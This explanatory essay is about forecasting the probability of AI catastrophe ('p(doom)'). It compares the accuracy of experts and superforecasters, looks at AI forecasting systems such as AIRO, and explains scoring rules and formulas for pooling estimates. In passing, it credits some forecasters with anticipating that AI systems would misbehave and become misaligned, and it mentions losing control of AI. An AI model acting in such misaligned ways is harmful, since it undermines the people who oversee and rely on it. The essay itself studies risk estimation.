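Both groups expected slower progress, but the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But they weren't independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models drove all four. Treating them as one surprise and comparing the groups' average probabilities gives a ratio of only about 2.5. That is still a reason to give the experts more weight on AI progress.

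The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tons that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, so their better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

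Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. The two groups both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that predicted the current trend would continue.

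The institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. The test was weak because it used only 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events or slow trends. A link could still exist, but these records don't yet show that more accurate forecasters favor a high or a low p(doom).

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

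### Who underestimated AI progress?

The errors continued after the tournament. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated that progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were the main group that overestimated it, and only slightly. Someone who assumed that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

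Benjamin Todd's examples of mistaken forecasts include his own. In August 2025, as a member of LEAP's panel, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

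Forecasters did better in other comparisons. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly the actual result. The median was also fairly close on two tests of programming and computer use, but it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. When the forecasts missed, they still tended to be too low.

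Some forecasters have expected AI to progress faster than it has. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems reaching superintelligence over the course of 2027. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they predicted, and later raised this to about 75%. At 75% of the predicted pace, a development expected after 12 months would take 16. Their revenue forecast, however, was too low. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

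### Why capabilities don't settle the risk

Someone who underestimated the speed of AI progress should change her p(doom), but only as far as her own views about rapid progress imply. Suppose a skeptic gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% if progress is rapid and 0.1% if it isn't. Her p(doom) is 0.29%. A more worried colleague gives rapid progress an 80% chance, and puts the risk at 30% if progress is rapid and 5% if it isn't, so his p(doom) is 25%.

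If both became certain that progress would be rapid, she would raise her estimate about sevenfold, to 2%, and he would move to 30%. The ratio of his estimate to hers would fall from 86 to 15, but the gap would grow from about 25 percentage points to 28. He would have been right about AI progress, and they would still disagree about whether very capable AI is likely to kill people.

According to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effects on employment or economic output by now, although most of them underestimated what it would be able to do. A forecaster can therefore misjudge AI's benchmark scores and still be right about its effects on the world.

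Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar pattern among forecasters known for taking AI seriously. In his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves and then develop into agents. But he also expected a large surge in AI propaganda, an internet split along ideological lines, and AI that changed many people's political views. The surge was smaller than he feared, the split didn't happen, and he now thinks he was probably wrong about persuasion.

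These mistakes matter for p(doom) because they concern how society responds to AI, and all were too pessimistic. But they are only a few examples from one essay, and none concerns losing control of AI. Cleo Nardo also credits this group of forecasters with anticipating misalignment problems by reasoning about them. That success is more relevant to catastrophe than a correct forecast of a test score, but predicting that AI systems will sometimes misbehave is easier than predicting whether people will stop them in time.

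### Biases on both sides

Biases could explain a high estimate or a low one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers. Those people may also be more likely to answer questions about it. A reader of *Is it so much to ask*, a post about combining estimates of existential risk, suggested that people interested in that risk are the most likely to take part in forecasts of it.

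A survey's result can change greatly depending on who responds. Imagine a field of 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 put the risk at 20% and 800 put it at 1%. The median is 1% and the mean is 4.8%. If half of the more worried group responds but only a tenth of the others do, the survey will collect 100 answers of 20% and 80 of 1%. Its median will be 20% and its mean 11.6%.

Superforecasters were also selected, in their case for accuracy on short-range questions, where it is often right to expect little change. That habit helps them predict next year's elections, but it could mislead them about a technology without precedent. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, allows that superforecasters may know too little about the subject and that experts may exaggerate the danger.

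Money can also affect what people say. A reader of Todd's earlier essay *The case for AGI by 2030* argued that the heads of AI companies have strong reasons to claim that powerful AI is close, because they need investors, and compared them to tobacco executives talking about the safety of tobacco. The warning is fair, but Todd's later comparison suggests that the AI executives exaggerated only slightly. A motive to mislead is a reason to check someone's forecasts, but their track record, if they have one, is better evidence than the motive.

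No such record exists for p(doom), and the motives are harder to judge. An executive who warns of extinction might frighten customers and invite regulation, or might impress investors with how powerful the product is. One who dismisses the danger might be protecting sales. Safety researchers may get more funding if people are worried, but they may also look foolish if their warnings seem exaggerated. Anyone who discounts one side's estimates for such reasons should look just as hard for reasons to discount the other's.

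### Forecasts made by AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares superforecasters with AI systems, which might seem to avoid these human biases. It uses questions about real events, half from data series such as stock prices and half from prediction platforms. In *How well can large language models predict the future*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, in an earlier round.

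The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute cautions that its human forecasts date from 2024, so it had to estimate how well superforecasters would do on more recent questions.

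Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer. But AI has also done well against people who were forecasting at the same time. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, in August 2026. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

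The Forecasting Research Institute now uses AI to forecast catastrophe too. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) takes the median of four models' estimates of the probability that AI will cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity. On 10 September 2026 the medians were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four estimates is the average of the middle two, and neither of those can exceed 7.5%, so three of the models must have given at least 4.5%.

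### Are AI forecasts independent of human opinion?

AIRO's models probably relied on human estimates to reach 6%, so their forecast is less useful as new evidence than an independent one would be. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) also explains that each model searches the web and reads sources before it answers. The model can easily find published estimates of the risk it is forecasting.

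All three of AIRO's medians are also within one percentage point of the AI experts' medians in the 2022 tournament. This could be a coincidence, or both sets of forecasts could be based on similar evidence. But if the models' forecasts were partly based on the experts' forecasts, counting both would count some of the same opinions twice. The four models aren't independent of each other, since two come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic.

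On ForecastBench, the influence of human opinion is easier to measure. For questions from prediction platforms, forecasters see a recent market price, which is a crowd's forecast. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored significantly worse than they would have by copying the price they saw. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that no forecaster had clearly beaten the price.

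Seeing the price raised the score of the benchmark's own baseline models from 51.5, on an index where always answering 50% earns 50 points, to 68.1, but simply copying the price would have earned them 70.9. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, so the best forecasters may add something beyond the price. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

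There is no reliable market price for human extinction, so success on these questions is little evidence of AIRO's accuracy. Alexander writes that AI and human forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. About a year before he wrote, the institute had found that AI did much worse on conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on such judgments.

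Testing AIRO's models without access to other people's estimates, or with false ones, would show how much their answers depend on those estimates. An answer that moved toward a false estimate would reflect opinion more than evidence. Even a model whose answer didn't move would still have learned about AI risk from people.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Ordinary scoring can't reward a correct forecast of extinction, because nobody would be left to reward. It can penalize a high estimate if humanity survives, but only after the forecast's deadline has passed. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to reward careful answers sooner.

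Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for distant questions, rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is (r − m)², where r is her report and m is the other group's median. She minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the value she expects m to have. If she privately thinks the risk is 5% but expects the median to be 0.5%, her best report is 0.5%.

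The method can still encourage honest work. If forecasters can't coordinate and each expects the others to study the evidence carefully, the best way to predict their answer may be to study it too. But the method directly measures how well people know each other's opinions, so two groups that both reported zero would also score perfectly.

This makes good reciprocal scores hard to interpret. In the tournament, the forecasters with the best scores also tended to give the lowest estimates of AI risk. They might have been better judges of the danger, but the people most worried about AI had also overestimated how worried others were, and reciprocal scoring penalizes that mistake whether or not their own worry was justified.

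The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards honesty in a different way. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted. In simplified form, the score is

ln(actual share ÷ predicted share).

Suppose a survey asks researchers whether their p(doom) is above 10%. Everyone predicts that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. Saying yes earns ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, while saying no earns ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. (A second score rewards people for accurate predictions of the shares.)

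A worried researcher has some reason to expect that "yes" will be surprisingly common, because her own worry is a sign that others may have noticed the same evidence, and people who aren't worried lack that sign. Under Prelec's assumptions, she therefore expects to do best by answering truthfully if others do the same. One assumption is that people start with the same beliefs and differ only in what they have learned since, which seems doubtful for AI risk. Even when the method gets people to say what they sincerely believe, they may be wrong.

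Prediction markets have a different problem, which is that their prices would barely reflect the risk of extinction. A ticket that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct is worthless to its owner, who will be dead when it pays, so its price would be close to zero even if every trader expected extinction. A ticket that pays $1 if humanity survives isn't much better. Its buyer loses her money only if humanity goes extinct, when she couldn't use it anyway. She therefore has little reason to pay less when the danger is high, except that she could have enjoyed spending the money before then.

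Smaller catastrophes distort prices too. Suppose a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity has a 5% chance of happening, and the exchange has a 50% chance of surviving it and paying out. A ticket that pays $1 if the disaster happens would then be worth about 2.5 cents instead of 5, and a reader who read the price as a probability would underestimate the risk by half.

Two people can avoid part of this problem if one side of the bet pays up front. Suppose a skeptic gives a worried person $100 now, and she agrees to repay him in ten years if humanity is still here. With no risk of doom, both would value $100 today the same as $150 in ten years. If he thinks the risk is negligible, he will want at least $150 back. If she puts the risk at 10%, she should be willing to repay up to 150/0.9, or about $167. At 50%, she should accept as much as $300.

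The most she would agree to repay is therefore evidence of her p(doom), but only if she is willing and able to spend the money in time. A real lender would also charge for the risk that she couldn't repay. Interest rates across the economy are even harder to interpret, because they can rise either when people expect AI to kill them or when they expect it to make them much richer.

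## How should several estimates be combined into one?

A government that can't tell which forecasters to trust may still need a single probability for its break-even calculation. It can get one by pooling, or combining several people's probabilities with a formula. Nearly all sensible formulas give similar results when forecasters roughly agree, but when they disagree as much as they do about AI, the choice of formula can change the result more than tenfold.

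Suppose five people estimate the probability of the same catastrophe, with the same deadline and condition, at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 25% and 90%.

### Four answers from five estimates

The arithmetic mean is (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n. The five estimates add up to 121.1%, so their mean is 24.2%. The median is the middle estimate, 5%.

A third formula uses odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 25% is odds of 1/3, and 90% is odds of 9. The geometric mean of n odds is

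(o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).

Here the odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.333 and 9. Their product is about 0.0000016, and its fifth root is about 0.069. Odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1 + o), which here is 6.5%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result, so people also call this method logarithmic pooling.

Extremizing raises the pooled odds to a power above 1, which moves the probability away from 50%. With a power of 1.5, odds of 0.069 become 0.018, and the pooled estimate falls to 1.8%.

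In the earlier example, where a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000 units, a precaution that removes a fifth of the risk is worth up to 48 units if the probability of catastrophe is 24.2%, but only 3.6 units if it is 1.8%. The table shows the effect of adding a very low or very high estimate from a sixth person.

| Formula | Five people | Sixth says one in a million | Sixth says 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|
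| Arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 20.2% | 36.8% |
| Median | 5% | 3% | 15% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.5% | 1.1% | 52% |
| Geometric mean, extremized by 1.5 | 1.8% | 0.1% | 53% |

When most estimates are low, the arithmetic mean depends mainly on the highest ones. The 90% estimate contributes 18 of the mean's 24.2 percentage points. Changing the 0.1% estimate to one in a billion would lower the mean by only 0.02 points.

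The median is unaffected by how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are, but it is sensitive to who is included. If two colleagues of the person at 1% join the group and give the same estimate, the median drops from 5% to 1%, while the arithmetic mean falls to 17.6% and the geometric mean to 3.8%.

The geometric mean of odds responds strongly to extreme estimates at either end, because it treats one in a million as being as far from even odds as 99.9999%. If someone says 0%, their odds are zero, so the product is zero and the pooled estimate is 0%, whatever everyone else thinks. Similarly, a single estimate of 100% makes the pooled estimate 100%. If one person says 0% and another says 100%, the formula gives no answer.

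Some superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did give AI extinction a probability of exactly zero, and among the rest the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. An analyst can replace the zeros with a tiny number, but the choice of number affects the pooled estimate. Replacing the sixth person's 0% with one in a million gives a pooled estimate of 1.1%, while replacing it with one in a billion gives 0.34%.

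### When is each formula right?

The right formula for combining estimates depends on where the estimates came from. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out which formula gives the correct probability in different situations and check the results by simulation.

Averaging estimates is right when only one of them applies and nobody knows which. Suppose a claim about "Cambridge" is 30% likely to be true if it refers to the English city and 80% likely if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If the speaker is equally likely to have meant either, the claim is 55% likely to be true.

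Multiplying the odds is right when people start at 50% and then see separate evidence. If one program analyzes an image, another analyzes the accompanying text, and each arrives at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. The geometric mean of odds is right when everyone has the same evidence and reads it correctly. It also works when two people with separate evidence both exaggerate by the right amount. If each reports 16 to 1 when their own evidence supports only 4 to 1, the mean is 16 to 1, which is also the correct combined figure.

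In simulations where the two reports drew on separate evidence, Tammet and colleagues found that a bettor who averaged them had about 1/478 as much money after 100 rounds as one who multiplied the odds. When only one of the two reports applied, multiplying the odds lost money and averaging made money. For any two reports, all three formulas give a result above 50% exactly when the reports add up to more than 100%. A test that only counts how often the pooled forecast was on the right side of 50% therefore gives all three the same score.

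A discussion of *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives two examples with the same estimates, in which averaging misleads in the first and helps in the second. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain, but the tenth person is wrong. In the second, the question is whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people estimate 1 in 100 million from the length of the sequence. The tenth has looked it up, found it in every known variant of the COVID virus, and says 1 in 10. Here the average is much closer to the truth than the estimate the other nine gave.

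The right answer sometimes lies outside the range of the estimates. In a card game discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum, a dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each privately tells you that the third has a 50% chance of winning. Neither can have the king, so the third player is certain to win.

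The five people in the AI example don't fit any of these situations neatly. They have read many of the same arguments, but each probably knows something the others don't, and they disagree about which assumptions to make. If we think one of them is right but have no idea who, we should use the arithmetic mean. If we think each has weighed everything, including the others' views, and made errors of their own, the geometric mean or the median is easier to defend.

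### What each formula keeps consistent

Another way to choose a formula is to decide what it should never do. For example, it shouldn't give different answers when we divide up the possibilities differently. Suppose three people are considering extinction, a lasting loss of control that people survive, and neither. Each person gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The arithmetic mean gives every outcome a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each one 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. The median gives each one 25%, for a total of 75%.

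An analyst can rescale the numbers so that they add up to 100%, but then the pooled chance of extinction depends on which outcomes the survey asks about. It is 32.5% if the survey asks only about extinction, and 33.3% if it also asks about the other two outcomes. In *Opinion Pooling* (2024), Elkin and Pettigrew give an example in which two people agree that there is a 50% chance of no rain but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Pooling their views on all three possibilities geometrically raises the chance of no rain to about 51.5%, although both people put it at 50%.

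The geometric mean works better when new evidence arrives. Suppose two people put the risk at 10% and 50%, then learn something that both consider nine times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Their estimates rise to 50% and 90%.

| | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 25%, then 75% | 75% |
| Arithmetic mean | 30%, then 79.4% | 70% |

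With the arithmetic mean, the result depends on whether the analyst pools the estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew don't think this is a serious flaw, because the person who gave the evidence a higher probability has shown better judgment and should now count for more. In the example, suppose the evidence had a 90% chance of appearing if catastrophe was coming and a 10% chance otherwise. The person at 50% then gave the evidence a 50% chance of appearing, and the person at 10% gave it an 18% chance. If we reweight them in that proportion, the second figure in the arithmetic row also becomes 79.4%.

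No standard formula has every attractive property. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) explains that, with more than two possible outcomes, only a weighted arithmetic mean both keeps an event's probability unchanged when everyone agrees on it and makes the pooled probability depend only on the probabilities people give that event. But with fixed weights, averaging the estimates before or after updating them on new evidence can change the result, unless one person gets all the weight.

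Even when every forecaster thinks two events are independent, neither kind of mean reliably preserves that independence. Suppose one person gives AI catastrophe and a major volcanic eruption a 10% chance each, another gives them 50% each, and both think the events are independent. The arithmetic means are 30% for each event and 13% for both happening, but two independent events with a 30% chance each would both happen only 9% of the time. A group that bet according to these averages would treat an eruption as a sign of AI catastrophe, though neither member thinks it is one.

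Pooling is also closely connected to scoring. According to *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), every proper scoring rule has a matching pooling formula, which guarantees the largest possible improvement over trusting one forecaster at random. For the Brier score, that formula is the arithmetic mean. The five people's average penalty exceeds the penalty of their mean by exactly the variance of their estimates, 0.116, whether or not the catastrophe happens. For the logarithmic score, it is the geometric mean of odds, whose penalty is 0.46 lower than the five people's average in either case. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proves a converse, that any formula satisfying a short list of natural conditions works by converting the forecasts to some other scale, averaging them there and converting the result back.

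This means that someone who picks a formula this way is also deciding how bad different errors are, though it doesn't tell us which scale to use.

### When extremizing helps

Extremizing makes sense when forecasters hold different evidence. If two people start at 50% and each finds separate evidence that takes them to 2/3, someone who had seen both pieces would be at 4/5. Averaging their estimates would give 2/3, as if there were only one piece of evidence. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows that the right adjustment shrinks smoothly as the forecasters' information overlaps more, and disappears when they all have the same information.

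Extremizing is easy to overdo. If five people say 5% because they all read the same article, that is one piece of evidence. Multiplying their odds as if they had investigated separately would give about 1 in 2.5 million. People who estimate the risk from AI share a small literature and often know each other's numbers, so the case for extremizing their estimates is much weaker than it would be for people with independent evidence.

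There is a further problem with extremizing p(doom), which is that we need to know where people started. Suppose two experts with separate evidence both say 25%. If they started at 50%, both found evidence against the event, and together they should be at 10%. If they started at 10%, both found evidence for it, and they should be at 50%. With a starting probability of π, the combined odds are

o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π.

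Ordinary extremizing assumes a starting probability of 50%, which is why it lowered the five people's 6.5% to 1.8%. But someone who thinks new technologies almost never destroy the world might start at 0.1%. Extremizing away from 0.1% with the same power of 1.5 raises the 6.5% to 37%, about twenty times the first answer. People disagree about the starting point as much as about anything else in this debate.

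### Giving people different weights

All of these formulas except the plain median weight everyone's estimate equally, but a weighted version can favor better forecasters. The weighted arithmetic mean is w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, and the weighted geometric mean raises each person's odds to the power of her weight and multiplies the results. The weights add up to 1 in both.

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes weighting each forecast by the probability that it is the best one, judged by its past performance. If we applied this method to the four AI results from the 2022 tournament, starting with equal weights and treating the four as a single surprise, the experts would get just over 70% of the weight. The weighted mean of the two groups' medians for AI extinction by 2100, 3% and 0.38%, would then be 2.3%, up from 1.7% with equal weights. If we treated the results as four independent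 surprises, the experts would get more than 98% of the weight and the mean would be almost 3%. Both calculations assume that people who are better at predicting test scores are better at predicting extinction, which nobody has shown.

The choice of scoring rule can also decide who gets more weight. Suppose two forecasters answer 100 questions about rare events, and one of the events happens. The first forecaster always says 0.01%, which is a hundred times too low, and the second always says 5%, five times too high. The first has the lower total penalty under the Brier score (1.00 against 1.15), but the second has the lower penalty under the logarithmic score (8.1 against 9.2). Roussos (2020), in *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty*, argues that every pooling method relies on value judgments hidden in such choices. He cautiously recommends the weighted arithmetic mean for policymakers,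 mainly because he finds many of the theoretical arguments about pooling irrelevant to the situations policymakers face.

### Treating opinions as evidence

A more ambitious approach is to treat other people's estimates as evidence, like a thermometer reading. The question is then how much more likely a person would be to give her estimate if catastrophe were coming:

new odds = old odds × P(estimate | catastrophe) / P(estimate | no catastrophe).

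Suppose an official who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 2% hears a safety researcher put it at 25%. She thinks such a researcher would have a 60% chance of saying this if catastrophe were coming and a 30% chance otherwise. The ratio of these chances is 2, so her odds double and her estimate rises to 3.9%. If she thinks anyone who chose that career would say 25% in either case, the ratio is 1 and she stays at 2%. A second researcher with separate evidence and a ratio of 2 would raise her estimate from 3.9% to 7.5%. But if he mostly repeats the first, the ratio for his estimate might be only 1.1, which would raise hers to 4.3%.

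This approach deals with overlapping evidence, biased selection and starting points together, and explains why the right answer can be outside the range of the estimates. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a doctor who is 97% sure that a dose is right and learns that an equally good colleague is 96% sure. Her colleague's opinion should probably make her more confident, but any average of the two estimates would lower her confidence.

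The ratios are hard to find. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* calls the approach natural but hard to apply, and says that in full generality it is beyond what computers can manage. The official has no record of what researchers say before AI catastrophes that happen and before those that don't, so she would have to invent the 60% and the 30%. Thinking about them is still worthwhile, because it forces her to say why a given opinion should change her mind.

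### Does pooling make forecasts more accurate?

Pooling usually helps a lot on questions with known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median in the 2022 tournament improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual participants. There was weak evidence that the medians beat an algorithm that predicted no change, but they didn't beat one that extended current trends.

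Part of this gain is automatic. The variance calculation above shows that the mean forecast always has a lower Brier penalty than the individual forecasts do on average, because their errors partly cancel. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the forecasters share. For example, superforecasters and experts both thought AI was very unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. It did, and any average of their forecasts would have been far too low.

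Pooling forecasts improves accuracy more than choosing one formula over another. The table shows scores for 899 resolved yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. Lower scores are better, and recent forecasts count for more.

| Formula | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
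| Geometric mean, extremized by 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |

Weighting by recency mattered more than the choice of formula. Without it, the geometric mean had a Brier score of 0.130 and the arithmetic mean 0.138. The extremized version has an unfair advantage because the analyst chose the power of 1.55 after seeing the answers. On a slightly smaller set of the same questions, a power of 2.5 improved the Brier score by 0.001 but worsened the logarithmic score from 0.370 to 0.386. In a separate tournament with 69 questions about world politics, the best power could have been anywhere from about 1.2 to 3.9.

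These results give some reason to prefer the geometric mean for ordinary questions, but they carry over poorly to AI catastrophe. About 36% of the Metaculus questions resolved "yes", so most were not about rare events. When everyone's estimate is between 10% and 90%, the arithmetic and geometric means usually differ by less than three percentage points, but in the five-person example they differ by almost 18.

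A fair test of a pooling formula would need many questions on which informed people had disagreed by a factor of a thousand, and enough of the events would have to happen. If 50 independent events each have a 2% probability, there is a 36% chance that none occurs, and a formula that always gave zero would then look perfect. Forecasters could build such a record from smaller disasters, but it would still be unclear whether people's errors about extinction follow the same pattern.

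### The attempt to "dissolve" AI risk

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered prizes for essays that changed its mind about the risk from AI. Bates's entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, gave a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe due to out-of-control AI and concluded that we more probably than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. These results came from a single choice about which kind of mean to use.

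Bates broke the catastrophe into a chain of steps, such as whether aligned AI would be much harder to build than misaligned AI. He took the range of probabilities for each step from a survey and used a computer to combine them into thousands of simulated forecasts. The risk was below 1% in about a third of these forecasts and above 35% in 7.6% of them. The figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds across all the forecasts, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 9.65%. The contest offered prizes for moving the fund's estimate below 7% or above 35%, so the essay seemed to make a case for a prize only if the geometric mean was used.

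A smaller version shows where the difference comes from. Suppose catastrophe requires five steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 20% or 80%. This makes 32 equally likely worlds. Across all 32, the geometric mean of the odds gives a risk of 1%, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 3.1%. Nearly three quarters of the arithmetic mean comes from the six most dangerous worlds, and the risk in each of the other 26 is about 2% or less.

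Critics argued that someone who doesn't know which of several probabilities is correct should use their arithmetic mean. One critic imagined an event equally likely to have a probability of 1% or 49%, and a bet that wins $80 if the event happens and loses $20 if it doesn't. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average, as anyone who could repeat it would find. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, which makes the bet seem to lose $11 on average.

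Bates's own results support the critics. If there is a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35%, such worlds alone add more than 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7 percentage points, to the overall probability of catastrophe, so it can't be 1.6%.

The geometric mean of odds also depends on how we describe our uncertainty. Suppose a ball has a 10% chance of being red. We could describe this as an even chance of drawing from an urn with 1% red balls or one with 19%, or as a 10% chance of drawing from an urn with 99.1% red balls and a 90% chance of drawing from one with 0.1%. The geometric mean of odds gives a 4.6% chance of red under the first description and 0.3% under the second, but a bet on red is worth the same under both.

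Bates replied that he thought the geometric mean was reasonable because his data came from a survey of people, and many forecasters pool people's opinions that way. He also said he cared much more about the spread of results than about any average, and compared relying on an average to buying trousers for the mean number of legs, 1.97.

The first reply is somewhat persuasive, but it undermines the rest of the essay. If the estimates differ only because people make different errors about a single probability, their spread is little evidence of how likely we are to live in a low-risk world. If the spread does describe the worlds we might live in, the arithmetic mean is the right average to use. The second reply is a good reason to find out which world we live in, as Bates recommended, but anyone who has to act before then still needs the overall probability, which is 9.65% in his model.

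That figure isn't reliable either, because it depends on how answers to different steps are combined. In the small version, suppose one pessimist gave all the 80% answers and one optimist gave all the 20% answers. If we keep each person's answers together, their totals are 32.8% and 0.03%, which average 16.4%. If each step's answer can come from either person, the average falls to 3.1%. The essay also assumed that its list of steps was correct. A later analysis that let people solve alignment before or after dangerous AI arrived lowered the estimated risk by about a third, although a reader had expected doubts about the list to raise it.

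### What to report beside the number

Of the options Elkin and Pettigrew consider, only reporting the whole set of estimates uncombined has every property on their list. Its weakness is that one person with an absurd view can stretch the range as far as she likes. Still, anyone who publishes a pooled p(doom) can print the set next to it, or at least the quartiles and extremes if there are hundreds of answers. A reader who sees only "6.5%" can't tell whether five people all said about 6.5% or gave answers ranging from 0.1% to 90%.

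She also needs to know who was asked, how many declined, and whether they had seen each other's answers. The report should give the exact event, deadline and condition, name the formula, and show what the other common formulas would have given. It should also give the replacement value if the analyst replaced zeros, the source of any weights, and the power and assumed starting point if the analyst extremized.

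A write-up of the five people's estimates needs only a few lines: "Five people, chosen because they disagree, gave estimates of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 25% and 90%. The median is 5%, the geometric mean of odds is 6.5%, and the arithmetic mean is 24.2%, three quarters of which comes from the 90% estimate. We weighted everyone equally because none of them has a track record on questions like this, and we did not extremize because they had read most of the same research."

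## What can be decided while the estimates still conflict?

An official who reads that write-up may not have to choose among its three pooled figures of 5%, 6.5% and 24.2%. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the probability of catastrophe is above 1%, all three figures support it. If it is worth taking only above 15%, only the arithmetic mean, 24.2%, supports it, and she needs another way to decide.

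### Comparing a policy with the whole range

The earlier example with two models shows when the disagreement matters. A catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units. Its probability is 20% in the high model and 0.1% in the low model, and each precaution in the table would cut the risk by a fifth.

| Cost of precaution | Break-even probability | Worth it at 0.1%? | Worth it at 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
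| 0.1 | 0.05% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 1% | No | Yes |
| 30 | 15% | No | Yes |
| 50 | 25% | No | No |

People only need to argue about the precautions costing 2 and 30, and even then they don't need an exact figure. Someone who estimates 2% and someone who estimates 10% can both reject the precaution costing 30, because both estimates are below its 15% threshold.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) recommends this kind of analysis when regulators know the limits of a range but not which values within it are likely. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and would bring benefits of $150 million to $5 billion, they can adopt it without knowing more.

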